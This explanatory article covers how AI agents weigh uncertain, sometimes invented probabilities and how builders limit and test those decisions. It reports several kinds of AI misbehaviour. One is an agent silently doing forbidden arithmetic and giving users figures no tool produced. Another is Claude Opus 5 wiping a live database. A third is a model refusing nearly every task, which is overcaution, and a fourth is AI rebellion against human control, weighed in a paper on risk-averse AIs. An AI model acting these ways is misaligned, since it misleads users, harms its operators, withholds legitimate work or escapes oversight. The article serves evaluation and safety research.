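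Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value." If the calculation leaves out waiting, the agent should delete the photographs if the chance of an audit is below 12.5%. Including the option to wait lowers the threshold for deleting them now to about 1.4%. An agent that makes up a 1% chance of an audit will delete them either way.

### Prohibitions that the agent doesn't weigh

The simplest limit is to rule out certain actions regardless of what the agent calculates. The shop could forbid its agent to send a refund to any card except the one used to pay for the order. The rule doesn't depend on a probability, so an agent that makes up a 0.1% chance of fraud still can't send the money to another card.

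Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit the gravest harms and leave much else to judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, mostly sets out factors for Claude to weigh, on the grounds that rules may fail to anticipate some situations. It also sets "hard constraints", things Claude should never do. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) lists a ban on helping with bioweapons among them, and Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) mentions a requirement not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

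According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic keeps these limits mainly because it worries that its attempt to give Claude good enough values will fail. The same reasoning applies to estimates, since a model whose judgment may be faulty may also misjudge when to make an exception. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

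OpenAI relies more on rules. In the 2025 edition of the Model Spec, neither users nor developers can override the "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions. If two of them conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI published a new edition on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found that the red lines, such as never helping to create biological or nuclear weapons, had not changed. But OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects, which covers actions like deleting files and sending emails, from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. A new section requires the model to support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it and shut it down.

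OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company also wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes minimizing harm as both respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences. Only the second requires an agent to make estimates. Neither company's document tells an agent whether to pay for a $120 headset, so the shop has to write prohibitions for its own risks.

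A prohibition works only if the agent recognises the cases it covers. Ordinary software can check some prohibitions, for example by comparing two card numbers. But to obey a ban on helping people make weapons, a model has to judge why someone is asking a chemistry question, so it still has to make the estimate that the ban was supposed to avoid.

Prohibitions are also easier to combine than duties, because an agent can obey any number of them by doing nothing. Inaction can therefore settle a conflict between prohibitions, but it isn't always harmless. For example, an agent that does nothing about a headset that can catch fire leaves it on sale.

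### Letting a person decide

For actions that are sometimes right, the agent can ask first. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent gains by doing so. In their model, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot is unsure of the action's utility to the person, $U$, but the person knows it. Switching off is worth 0. A rational person will allow the action if $U$ is positive and switch the robot off if it is negative, so by asking the robot gains

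$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The first term is the average result when the person stops every harmful action. The second is the best result the robot can expect by deciding alone. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to withdraw the headset from sale. It estimates a 60% chance that this would benefit the shop's owners by $1,000 and a 40% chance that it would cost them $1,000. Withdrawing it without asking is worth $200 on average. Asking first is worth $600 on average, because the owners will block the withdrawal if it is a mistake. Even after paying $14 for someone's time, the shop is on average $386 better off than if the agent hadn't asked.

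If the agent is falsely certain that the withdrawal is a good idea, it calculates that acting and asking are both worth $1,000 before the $14 cost of asking. It therefore no longer sees any reason to ask, and goes ahead. The shop still loses $386 on average.

People make mistakes as well. When the possible gain and loss are equal, and the person chooses wrongly with probability $e$ whatever the truth, an agent that is right with probability $p$ gains by asking only if

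$$e<1-p$$

An agent should defer to a person only if the person is wrong less often than the agent. An agent with a 60% chance of being right should ask an owner who is wrong 10% of the time, but an agent that believes it has a 95% chance should not. Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% success rate for its coding fixes, but the actual rate was 22%. An agent that overconfident would defer only to people who are wrong less than 23% of the time, although it is wrong 78% of the time.

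So the agent shouldn't decide for itself when it needs permission. The 2025 Model Spec describes a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model agree on in advance. It covers which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and waits for approval before booking anything. A builder can have ordinary software enforce a spending limit like this, regardless of how confident the agent is.

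### Making the agent averse to risk

Another approach is to change how the agent weighs good and bad outcomes. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, is concerned with a much larger danger than a bad refund, that of an AI with unintended goals trying to escape human control. It proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, and then paying them to cooperate. The recommended utility function for an AI with wealth $w$ is

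$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where a higher $\alpha$ means stronger risk aversion. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never exceeds 1.

In the main example, $\alpha$ is 0.01. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it vast resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing, so rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5. It also thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ dollars. Cooperation is better if

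$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5$$

which is true once $x$ is about $394. That works out at roughly 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe.

The limit on utility also protects against invented payoffs. This AI would rather have $1.01 for certain than a 1% chance of any sum, so a mugger who promised it a fortune would get very little. But invented probabilities can still mislead it. If the AI comes to believe that a rebellion has a 52% chance of success, no payment is large enough to make it cooperate, because the expected utility of cooperating can never exceed 0.51. People could leave more room for error by building a record of paying AIs what they promised. If the AI were 95% sure of being paid, a small error in its estimate of the rebellion's chances wouldn't matter. *Risk-Averse AIs* says that the method can't restrain an AI so powerful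 that it is almost sure to succeed. The method is aimed mainly at the weaker AIs that are likely to come first.

Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to steal. Given a choice between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of earning $394 by cooperating, the AI in the example cooperates, but a more risk-averse AI, with an $\alpha$ above about 0.07, would steal.

This kind of risk aversion applies to the AI's own resources, so it wouldn't make a refund agent more careful with the shop's money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) examines the risks an agent takes on someone else's behalf. In one example, Nate and Kate both like a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. They have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular restaurant and are certain to get one at the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance and Kate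 doesn't. An assistant that maximized expected utility would send both of them to the popular restaurant, and Kate would have reason to complain.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude. With an "off-the-shelf tool", the developer sets the attitude or keeps it within narrow limits, which a company might want if it could be liable for reckless decisions. Copying a user's attitude is hard because people's choices between hypothetical gambles don't reliably predict what they do with real ones.

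Most of this work concerns people who want to avoid the worst outcomes. An agent with that attitude still relies on its own probability estimates, so if it makes up a 99.99% chance that an action is safe, it may go ahead however cautious it is. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are uncertain, is more useful here. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention it but concentrate on aversion to the worst outcomes. If the chance of a false claim is between 5% and 20% according to the shop's records, an ambiguity-averse agent could assume 20%, calculate an expected loss of $24 from paying for the headset, and hand the claim over. To do this, it has to know which of its numbers are uncertain.

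### Choosing at random among ordinary actions

One response to the optimizer's curse is to optimize less hard. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed an agent that starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as the ways that staff have settled past claims. It ranks them by its own estimates, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random. Since no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, we have

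$$\text{expected harm}\le\frac{1}{q}\times\text{expected harm of an ordinary action}$$

Suppose staff have settled 10,000 claims, and in one of them they sent a customer's bank details to the wrong person, which cost the shop $20,000. The average harm is $2 per claim. If the agent chooses at random from the 10% of settlements it ranks highest, its expected harm is at most $20, even if it mistakenly ranks the harmful one first. With the same ranking, an agent that always takes the highest estimate would cost the shop the full $20,000. The $20 limit holds however bad the agent's estimates are, which is useful when the agent may have invented them.

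This limit makes the agent's choices less ambitious. If the values of ordinary actions follow a bell curve and the agent ranks them correctly, choosing from the top 10% gives an average result 1.75 standard deviations above the typical action. Choosing from the top 1% raises that to 2.67, but allows ten times as much harm as choosing from the top 10%.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks when the agent makes many decisions. A limit of $20 per claim still allows $200,000 of harm over 10,000 claims, compared with $20,000 for the staff. If a disaster takes three choices in a row, each from the top 10%, it could become 1,000 times as likely as before. The method also needs a set of actions known to be fairly safe. An agent can't use it to find a good solution that nobody has tried, and past settlements are little help with the first claim about a headset catching fire.

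A builder can get something similar by having a model propose ten actions independently and taking the one with the highest estimate. No action is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single proposal. This only helps if the model's typical proposals are safe. If the builder asks for one list of ten different ideas, the limit no longer applies, because the model may have to include strange ones to reach ten.

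### What the limits cost

Rules fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. For example, an agent that may refund only the original card can't refund an honest customer whose card was stolen and cancelled. The shop can let staff make exceptions, but somebody has to foresee that exceptions will be needed. Worked examples don't always help, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

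Deferral costs money too. If 10% of claims are false and every claim is for $120, paying all 10,000 without review loses the shop $120,000 a year, while reviewing them all carefully costs $140,000. OpenAI warns in the 2025 Model Spec that users asked to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. Staff who approve every claim without reading it catch no fraud, so each claim costs the shop $14 for the review and an average of $12 for the fraud. Similarly, in the off-switch game, asking a person who says yes to everything is worth exactly as much as acting alone, minus the cost of asking. Asking may be even worse in practice, because the managers will believe that someone is checking.

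A shop should send its reviewers only the claims where they can change the outcome. Asking them about a $40 cable has little point, and a reviewer who sees only twenty doubtful claims a day is more likely to read them.

The best argument for letting an agent calculate is that people can inspect a written calculation. If the agent writes down a 10% chance of fraud, a manager can ask where the number came from. Nobody can check a hunch this way, and a bad guess built into a fixed rule can also go unnoticed for years.

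### Whether the written calculation caused the choice

Inspecting a model's calculation is less useful if the model chose first and wrote the calculation to fit. Wu and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to suspect this. GPT-4o mini became much more cautious while hardly ever writing out the expected value, so something other than the written arithmetic must have changed its choices.

Smolin and Wilder's results are more encouraging, because the probabilities that strong models stated in one conversation predicted their decisions in others. But the stated probabilities may not have caused those decisions. The model may form a general impression that a claim looks honest, and that impression may produce both the low probability of fraud and the decision to pay.

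A builder can test whether an agent relies on its calculation by changing a number in it. Suppose the agent paid 200 claims for $120 headsets after writing that the chance of loss was 10%. The builder changes the 10% to 15% in the agent's written reasoning, corrects the arithmetic that follows, and lets the model continue from there. Paying now has an expected loss of $18, while a review costs $14, so an agent that relies on its calculation should hand the claims over. If it still pays 180 of them, the calculation had little effect on its choice. The test isn't perfect, since the model may notice that 15% doesn't fit the rest of its reasoning and go back to its original figure.

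Alternatively, the builder can have ordinary software do the calculation and carry out the result. Then the calculation certainly causes the choice, but a model already inclined to pay could still supply a probability that leads to payment. Asking for the probability in a separate conversation, without showing the model the payoffs, makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because a model can often infer what the number is for.

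A calculation the model wrote afterwards can still reveal a wrong price or a missing outcome, but it isn't good evidence of why the agent acted.

### Matching the limit to the decision

The limits work best on different decisions, and a shop could use several of them at once.

| Decision | Suitable limit | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is grave and software can recognise the action | A prohibition | Sending a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order |
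| The action is hard to undo but sometimes right | Deferral, at a point the shop has set | Deleting records or withdrawing a product |
| The odds are fairly well known and the stakes are large for the owner | The owner's own attitude to risk | Settling a $12,000 dispute |
| Staff have a long and safe record, but the agent's ranking is doubtful | A quantilizer | Choosing how to compensate a customer for a late delivery |
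| The action is cheap, common and easy to correct | Calculation within a spending limit | Paying for a $40 cable |

Even decisions about small payments need some protection against shared bias, because a model that misjudges one cable claim will probably misjudge the next thousand. A limit on each payment won't stop those losses from adding up, so the shop should also cap the total that all copies of the agent can pay out in a day.

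## A worked decision and how to test an agent's decisions

Caps and permissions still leave an agent many choices to make alone. The steps below draw on the research above to suggest how it could make one of these choices. Nobody has tested the steps as a single procedure, so they are a starting point rather than a standard.

1. Check prohibitions and authority. If a rule forbids the action, the agent doesn't take it. If the agent lacks permission, it asks. Expected value plays no part in either case.
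2. Look for a tested rule. If a simple rule has worked well on similar cases, the agent follows it unless this case differs in a way that matters.
3. Ask whether any plausible number would change the choice. If none would, the agent acts without calculating.
4. Label the source of each input, such as a measurement, a record of similar cases, an elicited estimate or an invention.
5. Compute the break-even probability and compare it with the evidence.
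6. Shrink the weak inputs toward typical values, and vary them across their plausible ranges.
7. Take the option that stays ahead throughout. If none does, gather more evidence, take a reversible step, or defer to a person.
8. Record the estimate, its source and the choice, so that someone can score the estimate later.

### A database migration tonight

An agent at a software company has permission to run a migration tonight. A migration changes how a database is organised, for example by splitting one table of customers into two. Running it tonight saves the staff 2 hours. If it fails and there is no backup, the company loses 400 hours of staff time. Making a backup first takes 0.5 hours and cuts that loss to 4 hours. The agent could also wait and ask someone in the morning, which is worth 0. If the chance of failure is $p$, the expected values in hours are

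$$\text{run at once: }2-400p\qquad\text{back up first: }1.5-4p\qquad\text{wait: }0$$

The agent has authority to run the migration (step 1), but it should also confirm that it is working on the right database. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"), Antipov (2026) retells the account of a developer who had let Claude Opus 5 run commands directly on a website's live database. Claude ran a command that needs a disposable "shadow" database, which the tool wipes and rebuilds, and gave it the live one. This reset all 22 tables, and the backups restored only part of the data. Claude was wrong about which database it was using, so an estimate of how often migrations fail wouldn't have helped. Software could have refused the command when the address matched the live database.

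"Back up first" is the ordinary rule for migrations (step 2), and nothing about this migration suggests an exception, so the agent could follow the rule and skip the remaining steps. Those steps are still useful here because they show what could happen if the agent calculated instead.

A plausible number could change the choice (step 3), as the table shows.

| Chance of failure | Source | Run at once | Back up first |
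|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Invented | 1.60 | 1.496 |
| 0.2% | Invented | 1.20 | 1.492 |
| 2% | 3 failures in 150 similar migrations | −6 | 1.42 |

An agent that invents a figure of 0.1% will skip the backup, and one that invents 0.2% will make it. The labels (step 4) show that the 2% is the only percentage based on evidence. The 0.5 hours comes from the log of earlier backups, and the 2 hours and the 400 hours are engineers' estimates.

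Running the migration immediately is better than backing up first only if the chance of failure is below 0.5/396, or about 0.126% (step 5). A statistical rule of thumb says that if something has not happened in $n$ trials, its true rate is probably below $3/n$. By this rule, the company would need about 2,400 migrations in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is low enough. After 150 migrations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 2%, about 16 times the break-even point. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who study the side effects of treatments, recommends the same formula and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. This matters here because a migration that corrupts a few hundred rows might be logged as a success.

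Shrinkage makes little difference here (step 6). If the agent's 0.1% gets the same weight as five past cases, combining it with the company's record lowers the failure rate only from 2% to 1.94%. The 400-hour loss is also uncertain, but at a 2% failure rate, running at once would be better than backing up first only if the loss were below 29 hours. If one backup in ten can't restore the data, backing up first has an expected value of 0.63 hours instead of 1.42, which is still far better than the −6 hours for running at once.

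So the agent backs up first, then runs the migration (step 7). It might also test the backup before starting. If one in ten backups is faulty and the agent can replace a faulty one, the test is worth doing if it takes less than 47 minutes of staff time. Antipov's article lists other precautions, including a trial run that changes nothing, read-only access by default, and a person's confirmation before any command that deletes data. The agent records "2%, from 3 failures in 150 similar migrations, backed up first" and later adds whether the migration failed (step 8).

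The full calculation gives the same answer as the rule. A shorter calculation using an invented figure of 0.1% would have led the agent to break the rule for a gain of about six minutes.

### The same decision with better records

Calculation would do better than a rule of thumb at a hosting company that runs thousands of migrations on databases of very different value. Suppose 4 of its 8,000 migrations that only added a column failed (0.05%), and 20 of its 1,000 migrations that rewrote existing data failed (2%). A backup still takes 0.5 hours and limits the loss to 4 hours. The last two columns give the expected loss in hours, including backup time.

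| Migration | Loss without a backup | Break-even probability | Failure rate | Run at once | Back up first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a column | 400 hours | 0.126% | 0.05% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Adds a column | 4,000 hours | 0.0125% | 0.05% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Rewrites data | 10 hours | 8.3% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Rewrites data | 400 hours | 0.126% | 2% | 8.00 | 0.58 |

The agent should run the migrations in the first and third rows immediately and back up before running the other two. A rule based only on the type of migration, or only on the size of the loss, would get some of these decisions wrong.

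But calculating saves only 18 minutes in the first row and 23 in the third, compared with always backing up. If someone records a 4,000-hour database as a 400-hour one, the agent skips a backup it needed and loses an average of 1.5 hours, which cancels about five of the 18-minute savings. The company benefits only if it runs many migrations and its records are mostly right.

### Changing the inputs

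To find out whether an agent uses its numbers, an evaluator can replace one with a false number of the same form and see whether the choice changes. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) creates false numbers by raising or lowering dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and moving percentages by 3–12 points. It leaves years unchanged.

Those changes can't test the migration agent, because an agent that calculated perfectly and one that ignored the numbers would both back up every time. Raising or lowering the 400 hours by up to 40% keeps the break-even probability between 0.09% and 0.21%, far below the 2% failure rate. Adding 3 to 12 points to the failure rate only makes the backup more attractive. The evaluator needs one change that takes the failure rate below the break-even point and another that doesn't. If the record becomes 3 failures in 15,000, an agent with permission to skip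 the backup should run the migration without one. If it becomes 6 in 150, the agent should still back up.

The size of the change also affects the result. In a task where models recommended advisors, *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared two ways of changing a client's details, replacing them with very different values or moving them by a single step. The two methods gave similar rankings of the details' importance but different figures for how much they mattered. An evaluator should therefore report how large the changes were.

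Some numbers shouldn't affect the agent's choice. Aggarwal, whose false market panels made some models more willing to forecast, also asked seven models about future cryptocurrency prices while varying the number of indicators on the panel. The indicators couldn't determine those prices, but the models gave a forecast 0% of the time with no indicators, 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven. The evaluator could similarly add the server's age and temperature to the migration request and check that the agent doesn't become more willing to skip the backup.

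An agent can pass all these tests and still be easy to fool. If it switches to running at once because of a false record, it has used the number correctly but has also believed the record. Finding out whether it would check a suspicious record requires a separate test, in which a reliable source contradicts the false record.

### Tracing the figures

Software can also flag every figure in an agent's answer that appears in neither the prompt nor a tool's output. A currency-conversion agent from a course that Google and Kaggle ran in November 2025 shows why this is useful. It has three tools: one looks up the fee, one looks up the exchange rate, and one is supposed to do the arithmetic. Under its instructions, the agent itself is "strictly prohibited from performing any arithmetic calculations", but the arithmetic tool can return a response that contains no number.

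Researchers ran the agent with Gemini 3 and looked at 20 runs in which this happened. In 16 of them, the agent gave the user a final amount that no tool had returned and never mentioned the problem. The rate ranged from 65% to 100% across all the models they tried. In some of its reasoning, Gemini 3 planned to do the sum "silently".

One objection is that the instructions were confusing. They told the agent to have the tool generate Python code for the calculation, so a tool that returned only code had arguably done its job. They also told the agent to stop if a tool reported an error, and this tool hadn't reported one. A reader who repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro found that it broke the rule every time with the original instructions, but never with clearer ones. The researchers replied that the ban on arithmetic was clear from the start, and that the reader wrote the new instructions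 already knowing what would go wrong.

The objection weakens the claim that the model deliberately broke a rule. But the check is just as useful, because either way the user received a figure with no source and couldn't have known that from the answer.

A flagged figure may have been calculated rather than invented. Gemini 3 usually got the sum right, and the migration agent's 0.126% wouldn't appear in any log either, because the agent calculated it. The evaluator should ask for the formula and inputs, then repeat the calculation. *TRACER* (2026) makes sources easier to check by requiring an agent to support each sentence with an exact quotation from a tool's output, and to say whether the sentence copies, summarises or draws an inference from it. An agent that had invented a 0.1% failure rate would have no suitable quotation to support it.

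The figures may still be wrong even if the software flags nothing. They may come from the agent's own notes, which the software should treat separately from tool output. A figure can also match the source but refer to the wrong thing. When Zhu and colleagues asked agents about the combined shareholdings of groups of firms, about 91% of the agents' figures matched the digits in the source, but fewer than half referred to what the agents said they did. The checking software can make mistakes too. After Zhu and colleagues fixed theirs, the share of Claude's figures it marked as referring to the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers hadn't changed.

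### Rewording the question and removing the calculation

The evaluator can ask for the same estimate again in different words, such as by asking how many of 10,000 similar migrations would fail. A disagreement between the two answers changes the decision only if they fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. Here, answers of 0.1% and 0.2% lead to different choices, while answers of 1% and 5% lead to the same one.

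Agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposal for checking numbers in models' answers, warns that models can give wrong values with little sign of uncertainty.

An evaluator can test whether calculating affects the agent's decisions by running the same cases twice, once with an instruction to calculate and once with an instruction to state only the choice. If the choices are nearly all the same, the written calculation probably adds text without changing much, though a reasoning model may still be calculating without showing it. If the choices differ, the cause may be the longer prompt, which can make a model more cautious in general. A third prompt, as long as the calculation prompt, that asks the agent to be careful but not to calculate helps separate the two effects. Calculating could also make the decisions worse, so the evaluator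 has to compare the losses that result from each set of choices.

### Scoring estimates against outcomes

Once the agent has recorded enough estimates, the evaluator can compare them with what happened. This requires more than one score, because estimates can be well calibrated without distinguishing successes from failures. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) measured calibration, discrimination and average squared error for three small coding models. One of their confidence measures used the probabilities that a model gave to its own words, adjusted to fit past results. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, this measure had a calibration error of only 0.002, but its discrimination was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Its average squared error was 0.230, about what the evaluator would get by using the model's overall success rate of 35.6% as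 every estimate.

A measure based on the model's internal activity when it chose its actions did much better on the same tasks, with a discrimination of 0.78 and an average squared error of 0.179. But using it requires access to the model's internals, and the experiment covered only coding tasks.

Models' average forecast can be accurate even when their individual forecasts are unreliable. In Aggarwal's experiment with share prices, the models' average forecast was a 49.1% chance of a rise, and prices rose in 50.6% of the cases. An evaluator who compared only these two figures would have missed that prices rose only 35% of the time when the models gave a chance of 55–65%, and 67% of the time when they gave 35–45%.

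The outcomes of old cases are already known, but a model may remember them from its training. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes at organisations, such as a software team's adoption of a coding assistant. It disguises 33 real changes, for example by replacing names, shifting dates and multiplying counts by hidden factors that leave the rates the same. It also asks about plausible changes that never happened, which can expose a model that predicts an effect whenever someone describes a change.

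Good scores on common events don't show that an agent can estimate rare ones. Among 2,000 migrations, a failure rate of 0.1% produces two failures on average and a rate of 0.2% produces four. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, even though the right choice tonight depends on which rate is correct.

### Scoring the first move

Sometimes an agent should neither act nor calculate yet, because something is missing. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) tested whether a model could tell what was missing. The test has 32 requests in eight groups of four. Each group has one request that the model can answer and three slightly edited versions that it can't. The table shows one group, with an equivalent for the migration agent.

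| Right first move | Unlu's example | Migration equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Read the second quarter's net revenue from a table | Migrate a named database, with permission to back it up |
| Clarify | Give the quarter's "revenue", when the table lists both gross and net | Migrate "the customer database", when there are two |
| Request support | Update a spreadsheet that the model can't edit | Migrate a database that the agent isn't allowed to back up |
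| Abstain | Give the fourth quarter's revenue, using only a table that ends with the third | Give the exact chance of failure, using only a description of the tables |

With an ordinary prompt, the model went ahead on 10 of the 24 requests it should have held back from. When the prompt named the four possible moves, it went ahead on only two. Adding a checklist, which asked about the user's intent, the tools, the evidence and the budget before each choice, produced the same scores, so the improvement seems to have come from the list of moves. An evaluator can learn this by removing a piece of reasoning and comparing the scores.

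A confidence score was less useful. When the model had to choose one of the four moves and state its confidence from 0 to 100, it never went ahead wrongly. But it chose the right alternative only 58% of the time, because it often abstained when it should have asked a question or requested access. A low score can indicate a problem with the migration request, but not whether the agent needs a database name or a permission.

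Unlu tested only one model. The conversation contained the correct answers, so the scores for the structured prompts are probably too high. The test also ends after the first move. An agent could correctly ask for permission to make a backup, receive it, and then run the migration without making one.

A high score may also come from a fault in the test. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. In about 30% of one model's attempts, nearly every message was a refusal, so its low success rate was a poor measure of its skill. In a migration test, such refusals would look like good behaviour, because an agent that refuses every request never skips a backup. The evaluator can guard against this by including cases where the agent should go ahead.

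The institute also used another language model to search some of the transcripts for refusals and other problems. This worked more reliably on single messages than on whole transcripts, and the researchers checked samples of both the positive and the negative results. An evaluator who uses a model to look for invented numbers should also check both kinds of results, since checking only the flagged answers won't reveal the ones the model missed.
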